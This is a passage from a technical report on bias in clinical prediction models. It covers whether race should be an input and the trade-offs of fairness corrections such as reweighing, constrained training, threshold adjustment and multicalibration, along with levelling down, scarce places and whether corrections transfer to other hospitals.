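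A model that ignores race must give family history the same weight for everyone, so it lowers a Black patient's predicted risk too much when the patient reports none. When Zink and colleagues let the weight vary by race and added a separate term for race, the model's predictions matched observed risk better in both groups. The share of Black participants among the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66% to 74%, while the AUC for Black participants barely changed, from 0.608 to 0.611. Much of the change probably came from the separate race term, which also reflects differences in screening and access to care. The study is therefore good evidence that including race improved this model, but weaker evidence about how much poor family history data mattered.

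### Recognising race without being given it

Leaving race out of the inputs does not guarantee that a model ignores it. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) note in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* that some AI models can predict race very accurately from chest X-rays or heart ultrasounds, even though people can see no sign of it in the images.

An auditor can test whether a diagnostic model encodes race by training a small program, called a probe, to predict race from the numbers that one of the model's internal layers produces for each image. If the probe predicts race better than chance in new patients, those numbers contain information about race. G-AUDIT's detectability score applies the same idea to a dataset.

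A probe can succeed even when the model doesn't use race to make a diagnosis. For example, race may be easy to predict from one internal number, but if the final layer gives that number a weight of zero, the number has no effect on the diagnosis. To test whether the model uses race, the auditor has to change the input or the internal representation and see whether the output changes. With a language model, they can alter the race in a text prompt. An X-ray has no race entry to edit, so the auditor can remove the part of the internal representation that predicts race, recalculate the diagnoses and measure the gaps again. Removing a random part of the same size provides a comparison.

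Even this test can mislead, because information about race may overlap with information about age or disease. If removing the information about race changes the diagnoses, the model may have been relying on medical information that was removed with it. Kashyap and colleagues trained models on a representation designed to hide sex or race. The AUC was between 0.50 and 0.52 for all four diseases, so the models did little better than guessing. Poor tuning may partly explain this, but the result shows that such a method can remove much of the information a model needs for diagnosis.

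### Cancer predictions without race

Some models predict less accurately when developers remove race as an input. In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction*, Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed race from a model that helps decide how often women should have mammograms and whether they need extra scans. Their data covered 931,186 women. Among women screened every year, the model without race predicted 39% fewer advanced cancers than occurred in Black women and 28% more than occurred in Asian women.

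Of the Black women who developed advanced cancer, the original model rated 75% as intermediate or high risk, while the model without race rated only 48% that way. For Asian women, the share rose from 6% to 17%. The AUC within each group hardly changed, so the harm came from scores that were too low or too high for the women's actual risk.

The original model's predictions matched the number of cancers exactly in every group, but a model with a separate term for each group will usually match each group's average in the data used to fit it. The original model also rated 59% of all Black women as being at intermediate or high risk, compared with 24% for the version without race. Most of these women would never develop advanced cancer, so using race could have exposed more of them to unnecessary scans and biopsies.

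In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about predicting whether cancer will return after surgery, but with more mixed results. They studied 4,230 patients in southern California and flagged anyone with a predicted risk of at least 5%.

| Group | Missed recurrences: without race, with race | False positive rate: without race, with race | Net benefit: without race, with race |
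|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1%, 7.9% | 69%, 64% | 62.7, 60.4 |
| Black | 8.3%, 7.0% | 65%, 75% | 72.5, 70.9 |
| Hispanic | 12.0%, 9.2% | 70%, 76% | 65.2, 66.2 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 10.0%, 1.6% | 64%, 82% | 65.7, 67.5 |

Net benefit here is a percentage of the highest possible value. Including race reduced missed recurrences in the three minority groups, but partly because the model flagged more people. For Black patients, net benefit was slightly lower with race than without it. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone closely would have had a net benefit of 67.5, higher than using either model. The numbers are also small, since missed recurrences among Asian and Pacific Islander patients fell from about six people to one.

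Fitting a separate model for each group made missed recurrences more equal among the groups but lowered the AUC for all of them, probably because each model was trained on fewer patients.

### The case for removing race

The strongest arguments for removing race come from equations that estimate how well an organ works. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021) describes how developers of a kidney equation found that it underestimated kidney function in Black patients and added a race term to raise those patients' estimates. As a result, fewer Black patients received a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease, a specialist referral or an assessment for a transplant. For example, if patients need an estimate below 20 to join a transplant list, a race term that raises a patient's estimate from 18 to 21 keeps that patient off the list.

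Supporters of the race term can argue that it made the estimates more accurate on average. Khor and colleagues cite research in which leaving race out of a kidney equation underestimated kidney function more in Black people than in White people, which could also lead to the wrong care. But the category "Black" includes people with very different bodies and histories, so a correction that is accurate on average can be wrong for an individual patient.

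Lung function equations raise a different problem, because they define what counts as normal. A patient breathes out as hard as possible into a spirometer, and the doctor compares the result with the value expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. The equations that an international group published in 2012 also used race, and predicted lower values for Black patients. If pollution, dangerous work or poverty caused part of that difference, the equations counted the damage as normal.

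Two large medical societies now recommend a race-averaged equation published in 2022. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that it has a hidden assumption of its own. They calculate how far it moves the expected value for Black patients towards the old value for White patients:

share of the gap treated as damage = (new value − old value for Black patients) / (old value for White patients − old value for Black patients)

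They used a US health survey to put this at 62%, but nobody knows whether that figure is right. If the old equations expected 3.5 litres from a White man and 3.0 from a Black man of the same age and height, the new equation would expect about 3.3 litres from both. A Black man who breathes out 2.6 litres would go from 87% of the expected amount to 79%, which could be low enough for a diagnosis. A White man who breathes out 2.75 litres would go from 79% to 83%, and could lose his diagnosis.

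Whether the change helps a patient depends on what a low result leads to. A low result may bring treatment or disability payments, but it can also disqualify someone from firefighting or lung cancer surgery. In 1978, a US safety regulation on cotton dust required a race adjustment to stop employers from turning away Black applicants, but the same adjustment can delay a patient's diagnosis.

### Deciding for a particular model

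Medical societies disagree about whether clinical equations should include race. According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, by May 2026 societies had removed it from equations for lung function, kidney function, heart disease risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies had refused to remove it from calculators for chest surgery and bone fractures, because they judged that the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved patients.

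A US government review, *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), supports deciding case by case whether an algorithm should use race. The review examined 58 studies and assessed the effects of 18 algorithms, 14 of which did not use race. Most of the 18 preserved or widened disparities. Three studies found that algorithms using race had reduced disparities, while the older kidney and lung equations, which also used race, had made them worse.

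The case for including race is strongest when a model predicts something that hospitals can check reliably, such as advanced cancer, and a higher score leads to useful care. The case is weaker when the label is biased, because a race term will reproduce the bias more precisely. If staff overlook a third of the cases in group B, a model that uses the patient's group as an input will learn to give B lower scores. The case is also weaker when the model defines what is normal, because matching the existing average can make the effects of deprivation look healthy.

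A better solution in many cases would be to replace race with the factors it stands in for. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) introduces ARC, a method that looks for individual measurements that explain the differences between racial groups and builds equations that use them instead of race. It then compares these with the race-adjusted equations on patients from the same dataset and from others. The paper applies ARC to lung function, using data on about 160,000 healthy adults. Until such replacements are available, staff can measure kidney function directly in patients whose estimate is close to a cut-off, so the decision doesn't depend on the race term.

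## Correcting the model

A team that trains its own model can correct a bias by changing the data, the label or the training, but a hospital that bought its model can usually change only how it uses the scores. If the audit shows that the label causes the bias, developers should replace it before trying anything else, because reweighing, constrained training and new thresholds all treat the label as correct.

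### Changing the data

Reweighing leaves the patients' records alone but changes how much each patient counts in training. The aim is to make the outcome equally common in every group. If group and outcome were unrelated, the share of patients who belong to group a and have outcome y would be P(a) × P(y). The actual share is P(a, y). Giving each of these patients the ratio of the two as a weight turns the actual share into the desired one:

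w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

In the running example, each group makes up half of the 2,000 patients, and 332 patients (16.6%) have the outcome. If group and outcome were unrelated, 8.3% of all patients would be in group B and have the outcome. The actual figure is 127 out of 2,000, or 6.35%, so each of these patients gets a weight of 8.3/6.35 = 1.31.

| Group | Weight with the outcome | Weight without the outcome |
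|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 1.05 |
| B | 1.31 | 0.96 |

After weighting, each group has the equivalent of 166 patients with the outcome and 834 without. A model that takes group as an input would then learn higher risks for B and lower ones for A. A score of 0.6 would become 0.67 in B and 0.54 in A, and a score of 0.2 would become 0.25 in B and 0.16 in A. The scores would no longer be calibrated, and the gap in sensitivity would stay the same because the hospital would still flag the same people at a threshold of 0.5.

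Reweighing makes more sense if the difference in outcome rates comes from how the data were collected, for example because ill patients in group B tend to go to another hospital. If the difference is real, reweighing trains the model on false outcome rates.

Collecting data from more patients in the worse-served group adds new information, but it is slow and doesn't always help. Methods such as AEquity are designed to predict where it will help, and developers can check by varying the group's share of the data they already have. A cheaper option is to enlarge the group with synthetic records or images, produced by a generative model trained on existing patients' data. But that model has only the same few patients from the group to learn from, so it can't supply a form of the disease that none of them had, and it will copy any errors in their labels. The test set should contain only real patients.

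Sometimes the problem is that the training data came from somewhere else. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* tested existing models on patients in Maryland and Florida. One of them, the CMS model, performed poorly in both states as supplied. Retraining it on local data improved its predictions and reduced the bias between groups.

### Changing the training

Developers can also write fairness into the training itself. Exponentiated gradient does this by setting a limit on the gaps:

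minimise L(f), subject to |g_k(f)| ≤ ε for every k

L(f) is the model's average prediction error, each g_k is a gap such as the difference in sensitivity between A and B, and ε is the largest gap the developers will accept. The software attaches a penalty to each gap. In every round it trains a model on data weighted according to the penalties, measures the gaps, and raises the penalty on any gap still above ε. If the model misses too many ill patients in B, for example, the next round gives missed cases in B more weight. The software ends up with a collection of models and picks one at random for each prediction, with probabilities chosen so that the gaps stay within the limit on average.

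This randomness is awkward in a hospital because the model may flag a patient on one run and not on the next, even if the patient's condition hasn't changed. Another drawback is that the limit applies only to the training data, so the gap may be larger in new patients.

Worst-group training has a different objective, which is to make the largest error in any group as small as possible:

minimise the maximum of L_A(f) and L_B(f)

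Here L_A and L_B are the average errors in each group. The software trains a model, finds the group with the larger error, gives that group more weight and repeats. This method doesn't reward making predictions worse for the better-served group. But the group with the larger error may be one whose outcomes are hard to predict or whose labels are unreliable. Extra weight won't help such a group, and it makes the model less accurate for the others. If the group is small, the model may memorise its patients.

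The result also depends on which error the training minimises. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) note in *Resource-constrained Fairness* that worst-group methods usually define harm as inaccuracy. In the running example, the model is less accurate in A, so this training would favour A, although sensitivity is lower in B. A team worried about missed cases should instead minimise the highest false negative rate in any group, while limiting false alarms.

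Adversarial training uses two networks. The first predicts the outcome. The second, called the adversary, tries to work out each patient's group from the first network's score or internal numbers. The first network is trained to

minimise (prediction error) − λ × (adversary's error)

Training alternates between the model and the adversary. A larger λ pushes the model harder to hide the patient's group. If the adversary sees only the score, this pushes the model towards demographic parity. If the adversary also sees the true outcome, it can succeed only by finding score differences between groups among patients with the same outcome, which pushes the model towards equalized odds.

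The usual failure is that the model discards medical information along with information about the group. Hiding race or sex had this or a similar effect in the experiments by Kashyap and colleagues, where the resulting models did little better than guessing. A weak adversary may also miss group information that is still in the model, which is harder to notice. Developers should therefore train a new probe on the finished model before they conclude that it hides the group.

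### Changing only the output

A hospital that has bought a model can recalibrate its scores. The hospital compares predicted with observed risk among its own recent patients and fits a correction for each group. If 20% of the patients in group B who score 10% have the outcome, their corrected score is 20%. The hospital's usual threshold then corresponds to the same risk in both groups. Recalibration normally keeps the order of patients within a group, so it can't help if the model ranks B's patients badly. In the running example, the scores are already calibrated, so recalibration would change nothing.

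The hospital can also set a separate threshold for each group. A program called a threshold optimiser searches for thresholds that bring the groups' chosen error rates close together while keeping other errors low. *Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities* used one to reduce differences between ethnic groups, and recommends the approach for developers who cannot control a model's training.

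To raise B's sensitivity from 38% to A's 59% in the running example, the hospital has to find 26 more patients with the outcome. The next patients to flag are the 220 who score 0.2. One in five of them has the outcome, so the hospital would have to flag about 132 (60%). They all have the same score, so the software would have to choose among them at random. B's positive predictive value would fall from 60% to 35%, and its false positive rate would rise from 4% to 16%, well above A's 10%.

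Reject option classification changes decisions only for patients whose scores are near the threshold, where the model is least certain. Within a chosen band, it gives the favourable decision to everyone in the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one to everyone in the other group. If being flagged is the favourable decision and the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the hospital would stop flagging all 200 of A's high-risk patients and would find nobody new in B. The example is extreme because it has only three scores, but a hospital using this method should at least consider a version that only adds flags.

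### Who bears the cost of extra flags

The drawbacks of separate thresholds fall mostly on the group the correction is supposed to help. In the running example, another 105 people in B get a false alarm. How much that matters depends on what a flag leads to. Staff also have more flags to answer, and they may start to take B's flags less seriously once only one in three is right.

*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme, PREDICT, that shows clinical teams the number of alerts, sensitivity and positive predictive value at several thresholds and lets them choose a threshold. A team can choose by deciding how many alerts staff will answer for each real case, such as two or three. B's flags would now amount to 2.8 alerts per real case, so a team willing to answer three could accept them.

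The change looks worse when measured by net benefit. At the hospital's threshold of 0.5, where one false alarm cancels one detected case, B's net benefit falls from 16 to −63 per 1,000 patients. If a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, then 0.5 was already too high a threshold for both groups, because A's patients who score 0.2 are just as likely to be ill as the patients in B whom the hospital has started to flag.

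When scores are calibrated in both groups, lowering the threshold for everyone is usually easier to defend than lowering it for one group. Separate thresholds are more reasonable if the scores understate one group's risk and the hospital has too little data to recalibrate them. However, the law may restrict thresholds based on race or sex.

### Levelling down

A much easier way to make sensitivity equal in the running example is to stop flagging 71 of the 200 high-risk patients in A. A's sensitivity would fall to 38%, the same as B's. The model would miss about 43 more people who have the outcome, and nobody in B would benefit.

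Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that this is a natural result of how fairness methods work. Most of them search for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality condition, and the way to satisfy it with the least loss of accuracy is to change the decisions the model is least confident about, whichever group they are in. In the example, removing 71 flags in A reduces the number of correct predictions by 14, while adding 132 flags in B reduces it by 79, so software that maximises accuracy would remove the flags in A.

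When example code from two popular toolkits was run on income and credit data, Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient and AI Fairness 360's reweighing both narrowed the gap between groups partly by lowering the better-off group's rates. Research on computer vision also found that most fairness methods reduced average sensitivity in every group.

An auditor who looks only at the gap can't detect levelling down, because the gap is zero whether both groups are at 59% or both are at 38%. The report on a correction should therefore include each group's sensitivity, false positive rate and positive predictive value before and after, measured on the same patients. Counting the patients who lost a flag and turned out to have the outcome also helps, because a count (43 in the example) is harder to overlook than a change in a rate.

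Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the equality condition with a minimum for every group. If the hospital required a sensitivity of at least 50%, it would flag about 78 more patients in B and change nothing for A. The model can meet a minimum without making any group worse off, but someone has to choose the minimum and deal with the extra false alarms. On the income data, this approach usually reduced accuracy more than an equality condition did for the same gap.

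### When places are scarce

The objection to levelling down is strongest when one group's loss does nothing for the other. Goethals and colleagues point out, however, that when a hospital has a fixed number of places and all are in use, one group can get more only if another gets fewer. They count it as levelling down if the hospital leaves places empty to make the numbers equal, but not if it moves places from one group to another.

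They also prove that, with a fixed number of places, the allocation that most helps the worst-off group makes harm equal across groups, provided that giving a group more places always reduces its harm. If one group were doing better than the others, moving a place from it would help the group doing worst. To find the thresholds, the software picks a false negative rate, sets each group's threshold to achieve it, and counts how many patients this would flag. It then tries other rates until the total matches the number of places.

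Equalising sensitivity in the care-management programme, which has 280 places, gives a sensitivity of 45% in both groups. About 46 places move from high-risk patients in A to medium-risk patients in B. The programme reaches 28 fewer people with the outcome in A and 9 more in B, so the total falls from 168 to 150. Whether that is worth doing is a moral question. Someone who counts each person in need equally will object to reaching 18 fewer of them, but those who think B's patients have been passed over for years may accept it.

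Making sensitivity equal often lowers the positive predictive value by less than the nearly 7 percentage points in the running example. Across six datasets, Goethals and colleagues found a drop of 1.4 points or less, averaged over all possible numbers of places. In the only medical dataset, a collection of skin photographs, the drop was close to zero, but the groups had very similar outcome rates. The drop also varied with the number of places, so a hospital should calculate it for its own capacity.

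*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests a stricter rule, which seeks equal benefit but never leaves a group worse off than it would be without any correction. Because all 280 places are in use, this rule would forbid moving any from A to B. The only correction it would allow is paying for more places, and it would take another 132 to bring B up to 59%.

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, argue that correcting the model can't solve the problem alone when demand far exceeds supply. They derive a formula for the relative disparity D between two groups:

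D ∝ exp(t × ρ × Δ)

Here t is the threshold, which rises with scarcity, ρ is how accurately the model ranks people, and Δ is the underlying gap between the groups. Because the three multiply, a more accurate model produces a larger disparity, and scarcity magnifies the effect. They tested the formula in simulations and on data from Canadian child welfare and American cancer care. The running example follows the same pattern. With 280 places, the model selects people in A 2.5 times as often as people in B. With 800 places, enough for everyone who scores 0.2 or more, the ratio falls to 1.7. A larger ratio doesn't necessarily mean more bias, though, because A's patients are ill more often.

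### Three corrections in opioid treatment

Many people who take medication for opioid addiction leave treatment early, which raises their risk of relapse and overdose. Clinics can offer reminders, counselling or help with transport, but not to everyone. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict who would drop out, using 25 facts recorded at admission. Their data covered 366,825 US outpatient treatment episodes that ended between 2015 and 2019. They compared four types of model over ten random splits of the data, and tried to reduce bias with reweighing, exponentiated gradient and a threshold optimiser.

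The best model was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, but its AUC was only 0.69. The table gives its results for each racial group before and after correction.

| Correction | Sensitivity: White, Black | False positive rate: White, Black |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56%, 79% | 30%, 57% |
| Reweighing | 60%, 61% | 34%, 37% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 75%, 76% | 50%, 54% |
| Threshold optimiser | 62%, 62% | 37%, 38% |

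All three methods nearly closed both gaps, but in different ways. Reweighing did so mainly by flagging fewer Black patients. Out of every 100 Black patients who went on to drop out, it flagged 18 fewer than before, while out of every 100 White patients who did, it flagged only 4 more. If flagged patients get help, this is close to levelling down. Exponentiated gradient instead flagged many more White patients, including half of those who would not have dropped out. An auditor who looked only at the gaps would miss this difference.

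It is also unclear how much needed correcting. The study's figures imply that, before any correction, about 68% of flagged patients in both groups dropped out, so a flag was equally reliable for each. Recorded dropout was more common among Black patients (60% against 53%). In a weak model, most scores are close to the average, so a modest difference in risk can move many people across the threshold. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model used race as a shortcut. Removing race barely changed the AUC and cut the gap in false positive rates from 27 points to 16. That fits their explanation, but it doesn't rule out a real difference in risk that other inputs also reflect. The label is also questionable, because it counts patients who were expelled from a clinic or jailed as not having dropped out.

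Reweighing had an even larger effect across age groups. A second set of models predicted who would stay in treatment for more than 180 days. Reweighing cut sensitivity among the oldest patients from 67% to 28%, while among those aged 18 to 24 it rose only from 22% to 29%. The threshold optimiser brought sensitivity to about 65% in every age group, but the false positive rate for patients aged 25 to 54 rose from 11% to 41%.

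Whether a correction was usable, and how well it worked, also depended on the type of model. Wang and colleagues did not use exponentiated gradient on their neural network, because the method needs models that train reliably on weighted data. The threshold optimiser narrowed the network's racial gap in false positive rates for dropout from 28 percentage points to only 20, and raised the rate for Black patients from 57% to 67%. Wang and colleagues think this happened because the network's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a modest change of threshold would alter the decision for few patients.

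They recommend reweighing as a simple first step for teams that can retrain the model, exponentiated gradient for teams that want to set an explicit limit on the gap, and the threshold optimiser for models that the hospital can't change. This is a sensible guide to what is practical, but the results do not show that any of the three methods would help patients, because nobody used the corrected models in a clinic.

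*Mitigating Sociodemographic Bias in Opioid Use Disorder Prediction* adjusted thresholds to reduce the gaps between groups, but limited how far performance could fall by requiring a sensitivity of at least 70% and an accuracy of at least 50%. The accuracy requirement is very loose, since guessing by coin toss would average 50%. Sensitivity rose in every group, so there was no levelling down on that measure, but accuracy and specificity fell.

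### Single or combined groups in emergency admissions

Correcting a model separately for race and sex may still leave it biased for a combined group, such as Asian men. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether correcting for combined groups directly works better. The models predict which emergency patients will need a hospital bed, so that staff can start looking for one early. The study used data from 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital.

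They tried two corrections. One, multicalibration, takes a finished model and sorts each group's patients into bands by predicted risk. If the average prediction in a band differs from the observed rate by more than a set limit, here one percentage point, the software adjusts the predictions. Each patient belongs to several groups, so an adjustment for one group can push another's predictions outside the limit, and the software repeats the checks until all the bands are within it. It ignores any band with less than 0.1% of the patients, because differences in such small bands may be due to chance.

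The other correction was a form of worst-group training. It searches for models that combine a low false negative rate in the worst-served group with a high average of sensitivity and specificity overall. Lett and colleagues chose it partly to avoid levelling down.

The table gives average results across the combined groups, such as Black women, for the main type of model. Calibration error is the typical difference between predicted and observed risk.

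| Measure | No correction | Single characteristics | Combined groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, Beth Israel Deaconess | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Calibration error, Boston Children's | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| False negative rate, Beth Israel Deaconess | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

At Boston Children's, correcting for combined groups lowered the false negative rate from 10.8% to 10.2%. The AUC stayed within 0.01 of the original at both hospitals.

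Correcting for combined groups was consistently slightly better than correcting for single characteristics. At Beth Israel Deaconess, it found about 7 more out of every 1,000 admitted patients. Because the model's overall ability to rank patients barely changed, some of the improvement probably came from flagging more people. The p-values are mostly below 0.001, but they come from 100 random splits of the same patients, so they are good evidence of a difference on these data and much weaker evidence of one in future patients. For the smallest group, American Indian and Alaska Native men, the false negative rate fell from 21.8% to 20.6%, with intervals more than ten percentage points wide.

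Neither correction can detect bias in the label, which here is the decision to admit. At Beth Israel Deaconess, staff admitted 39% of White patients and 14% of Black patients. Some of that difference may reflect how ill the patients were, since people who can't easily see a family doctor may come to the emergency department with milder problems. But if doctors are less likely to admit Black patients who need a bed than White patients who need one, even a perfectly multicalibrated model will reproduce that bias in its predictions.

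### What the wider evidence shows

*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies that tried to correct racial, ethnic or other bias in clinical algorithms. Twenty-one changed the design of the model, for instance by adding or removing race as an input, or by building a separate model for each group. Ten resampled, reweighted or altered the training data, and nine changed the training process. Most of those that changed the model's output recalibrated it. Only two studies used adversarial training.

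Thirty of the 35 studies reported that their correction worked, including every study that changed the data or the training. This success rate means little because the researchers chose their own definitions of success, and none asked patients or clinicians how large a reduction in bias would matter. The reviewers also suspect that researchers are less likely to publish failures. All the studies used past records, and none tested a correction in clinical use.

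The review's classification is sometimes puzzling. For example, it lists the study of the health-cost algorithm as finding no effect, although replacing the label in that study greatly reduced the measured bias. The review's search stopped in November 2022, so it leaves out large language models and the more recent studies of opioid treatment and emergency admissions. Those two studies do report results for each group, so readers can see which groups gained and which lost.

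### From cause to correction

No correction in these studies worked best for every model and group, so it is better to choose one based on the cause of the gap than on its average performance. The table lists the correction that most directly addresses each cause, and the best substitute if the hospital can't retrain the model.

| Cause of the gap | If developers can retrain the model | If the hospital can change only the output |
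|---|---|---|
| The label misses or understates illness in one group | Change the label | Recalibrate against an independent measure of health, or stop using the score for this decision |
| Too few patients from one group, and trials show that more would help | Collect more data, or try worst-group training in the meantime | Recalibrate by group if there are enough outcomes |
| The hospital's patients differ from those in the training data | Retrain on local data | Recalibrate on local data |
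| A shortcut, such as the type of camera | Choose or weight the data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label | Standardise the equipment, or don't use the model where the shortcut misleads it |
| An input is less accurate for one group | Improve the measurement, then retrain | Improve the measurement and check the scores again |
| An input means something different in each group | Let its weight vary by group, or replace it | Recalibrate by group, which corrects the average but not the ranking |
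| Training favoured the larger group | Worst-group training, or a minimum sensitivity for every group | Recalibrate by group |
| Scores are too low for one group but rank its patients well | Recalibrate by group | Recalibrate by group |
| Scores are calibrated, and the groups differ in their mix of cases | Add an input that identifies more of the ill patients | Lower the threshold for everyone if missed cases matter more than false alarms |
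| There are too few places for everyone in need | Add places, or decide openly how to share them | Add places, or decide openly how to share them |

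## Testing whether a correction holds at another hospital

A correction that closes a gap at one hospital can fail at another because hospitals differ in patients, equipment, outcome rates and record-keeping. A second hospital may see group B's patients earlier in their illness, use a different scanner, or order fewer blood tests for people without insurance. Each of these differences can change one group's scores more than the other's. Uncorrected models also often perform worse at new sites. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that specificity fell by up to 24% on outside data, although sensitivity stayed above 85% in most tests.

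### What survives a change in outcome rates

In the running example, the hospital raised B's sensitivity from 38% to 59%, the same as A's, by also flagging 60% of the patients in B who score 0.2. Suppose a second hospital adopts this rule, and the outcome is twice as common in group B there. If ill patients have the same spread of scores as at the first hospital, and so do healthy patients, the rule still catches 59% of the ill patients in B. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that a rule that satisfies equal opportunity or equalized odds always still satisfies it after this kind of change.

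The share of patients flagged does change, because it depends on how common the outcome is (p):

share flagged = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate

In B it rises from 21% to 27%, and the positive predictive value (PPV) rises from 35% to 56%. A correction that equalised either of these measures at the first hospital would generally not equalise it at the second.

Equal sensitivity does not carry over if the scores of ill patients change. Suppose the outcome is as common as before, but B's patients come to the second hospital earlier in their illness, when the signs are weaker. Of the 127 with the outcome, 30 score 0.6 and 50 score 0.2, instead of 48 and 44. The rule now flags all 30 patients who score 0.6 and 60% of the 50 who score 0.2, for a total of 60 patients, or 47% of those with the outcome. If nothing has changed for A, sensitivity is now 11 percentage points lower for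 B than for A.

Without the correction, though, B's sensitivity at the second hospital would be 24% and the gap would be 35 points. The correction misses its target but still helps. An auditor can see this only by running both versions of the model at the second hospital.

### A correction that failed within one hospital

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) give two medical examples in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*. The first is a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs, trained on 12,024 cases from an American teledermatology service. Nobody had corrected it for bias, because it already seemed fair. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was about 1 percentage point on American cases, but almost 13 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

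The second example did test a correction. The team trained a model on patients in a Boston hospital's general intensive care units to predict whether a patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days, then tested it in the same hospital's cardiac units. In both places, accuracy differed by up to about 7 points between age groups. The team then adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units. This cut the accuracy gap there to 0.8 points but raised it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units. A likely reason is that the original model performed relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units but relatively well for them in the cardiac units. Adjusting the predictions in their favour would then narrow the gap in the general units but widen it in the cardiac units.

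Schrouff and colleagues also tested which variables differed between the sites. For each variable, they weighted the patients so that both sites matched on its causes, then compared the variable. For example, they matched the American and Colombian patients on age and sex before comparing how common each skin condition was. The age mix, the frequency of three conditions and the images all differed. When so much differs at once, guarantees like Asiaee and Aryan's no longer apply. These tests can miss a difference if the second site supplies few cases, so finding none does not prove that a correction will carry over.

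### Corrected X-ray models in new places

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the problem on a much larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods, including reweighting, worst-group training and adversarial training. They trained each combination with 12 settings and three random starts. They then tested the models on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, measuring how much the rate of errors that would leave an ill patient undiagnosed differed between patient groups.

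The corrections worked well on the Boston data. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a gap of 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults, and several methods closed it with little loss of AUC. However, among models that predict "no finding", those with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration.

Models with a high AUC in Boston usually had a high AUC elsewhere too, but the gap between patient groups was much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, with patients compared by age, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For a collapsed lung, with patients compared by sex and race together, it was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic, five had a negative correlation and three had a weak positive one. In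 the other eight, a small gap in Boston was a reasonably good predictor of a small gap elsewhere.

To find out why a gap has changed, an auditor can split it into parts:

gap at the new site = gap at home + (change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate)

One uncorrected model, trained at Stanford to predict "no finding", had false positive rates that differed by only 0.1 points between women and men. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Because the rate rose much more for women, the next step would be to find out what differed about their X-rays or labels.

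### Choosing a model before seeing the new site

Developers often have to choose a model before they have any data from the site that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making this choice with the original data alone. They kept only models that performed nearly as well overall as the best ordinary model, then compared each rule's choice with the model that had the smallest gap at the new site.

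Across 42 combinations of dataset, task and patient characteristic, choosing the model whose internal numbers contained the least information about a patient's group led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest gap in the original data. The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁴ overstates the certainty of this result. It seems to come from comparing 1,000 resamples of the results, and many of the 42 combinations share the same X-rays.

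Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) warn against aiming to hide group membership in a model's internal numbers in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* If those numbers have the same distribution in both groups, the model must flag the same share of each, so it must make errors when outcome rates differ. In the running example, the rates are 20.5% and 12.7%, so the two groups' error rates would have to add up to at least 7.8%. Group membership hidden at one hospital can also become detectable at another where outcome rates differ. In a test on census records of income, hiding most of the group information widened the gap in error rates from 28 to 40 percentage points and lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.79.

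Parikh and colleagues also found that most methods for removing group information leave much of it in place, and they suspect this is why earlier studies found benefits. If so, the two studies are compatible. It may be sensible to choose, among equally accurate models, the one that encodes the least group information, but forcing a model to encode less can do harm.

### Newer attempts

In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) report a correction that did carry over to another hospital. They replaced the last layer of a chest X-ray network with gradient boosting and prioritised training images that were under-represented or difficult for the model. This combination reduced gaps by sex, age and race the most, on X-rays from both Stanford and Boston.

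This result is hard to interpret because it compares groups on AUPRC, the area under a curve of PPV against sensitivity. AUPRC depends on how common the disease is, and a model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the disease's frequency. In the Stanford data, 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients had an enlarged heart, so random guessing would produce a gap of nearly 7 points. A smaller gap in AUPRC therefore does not necessarily mean more equal error rates.

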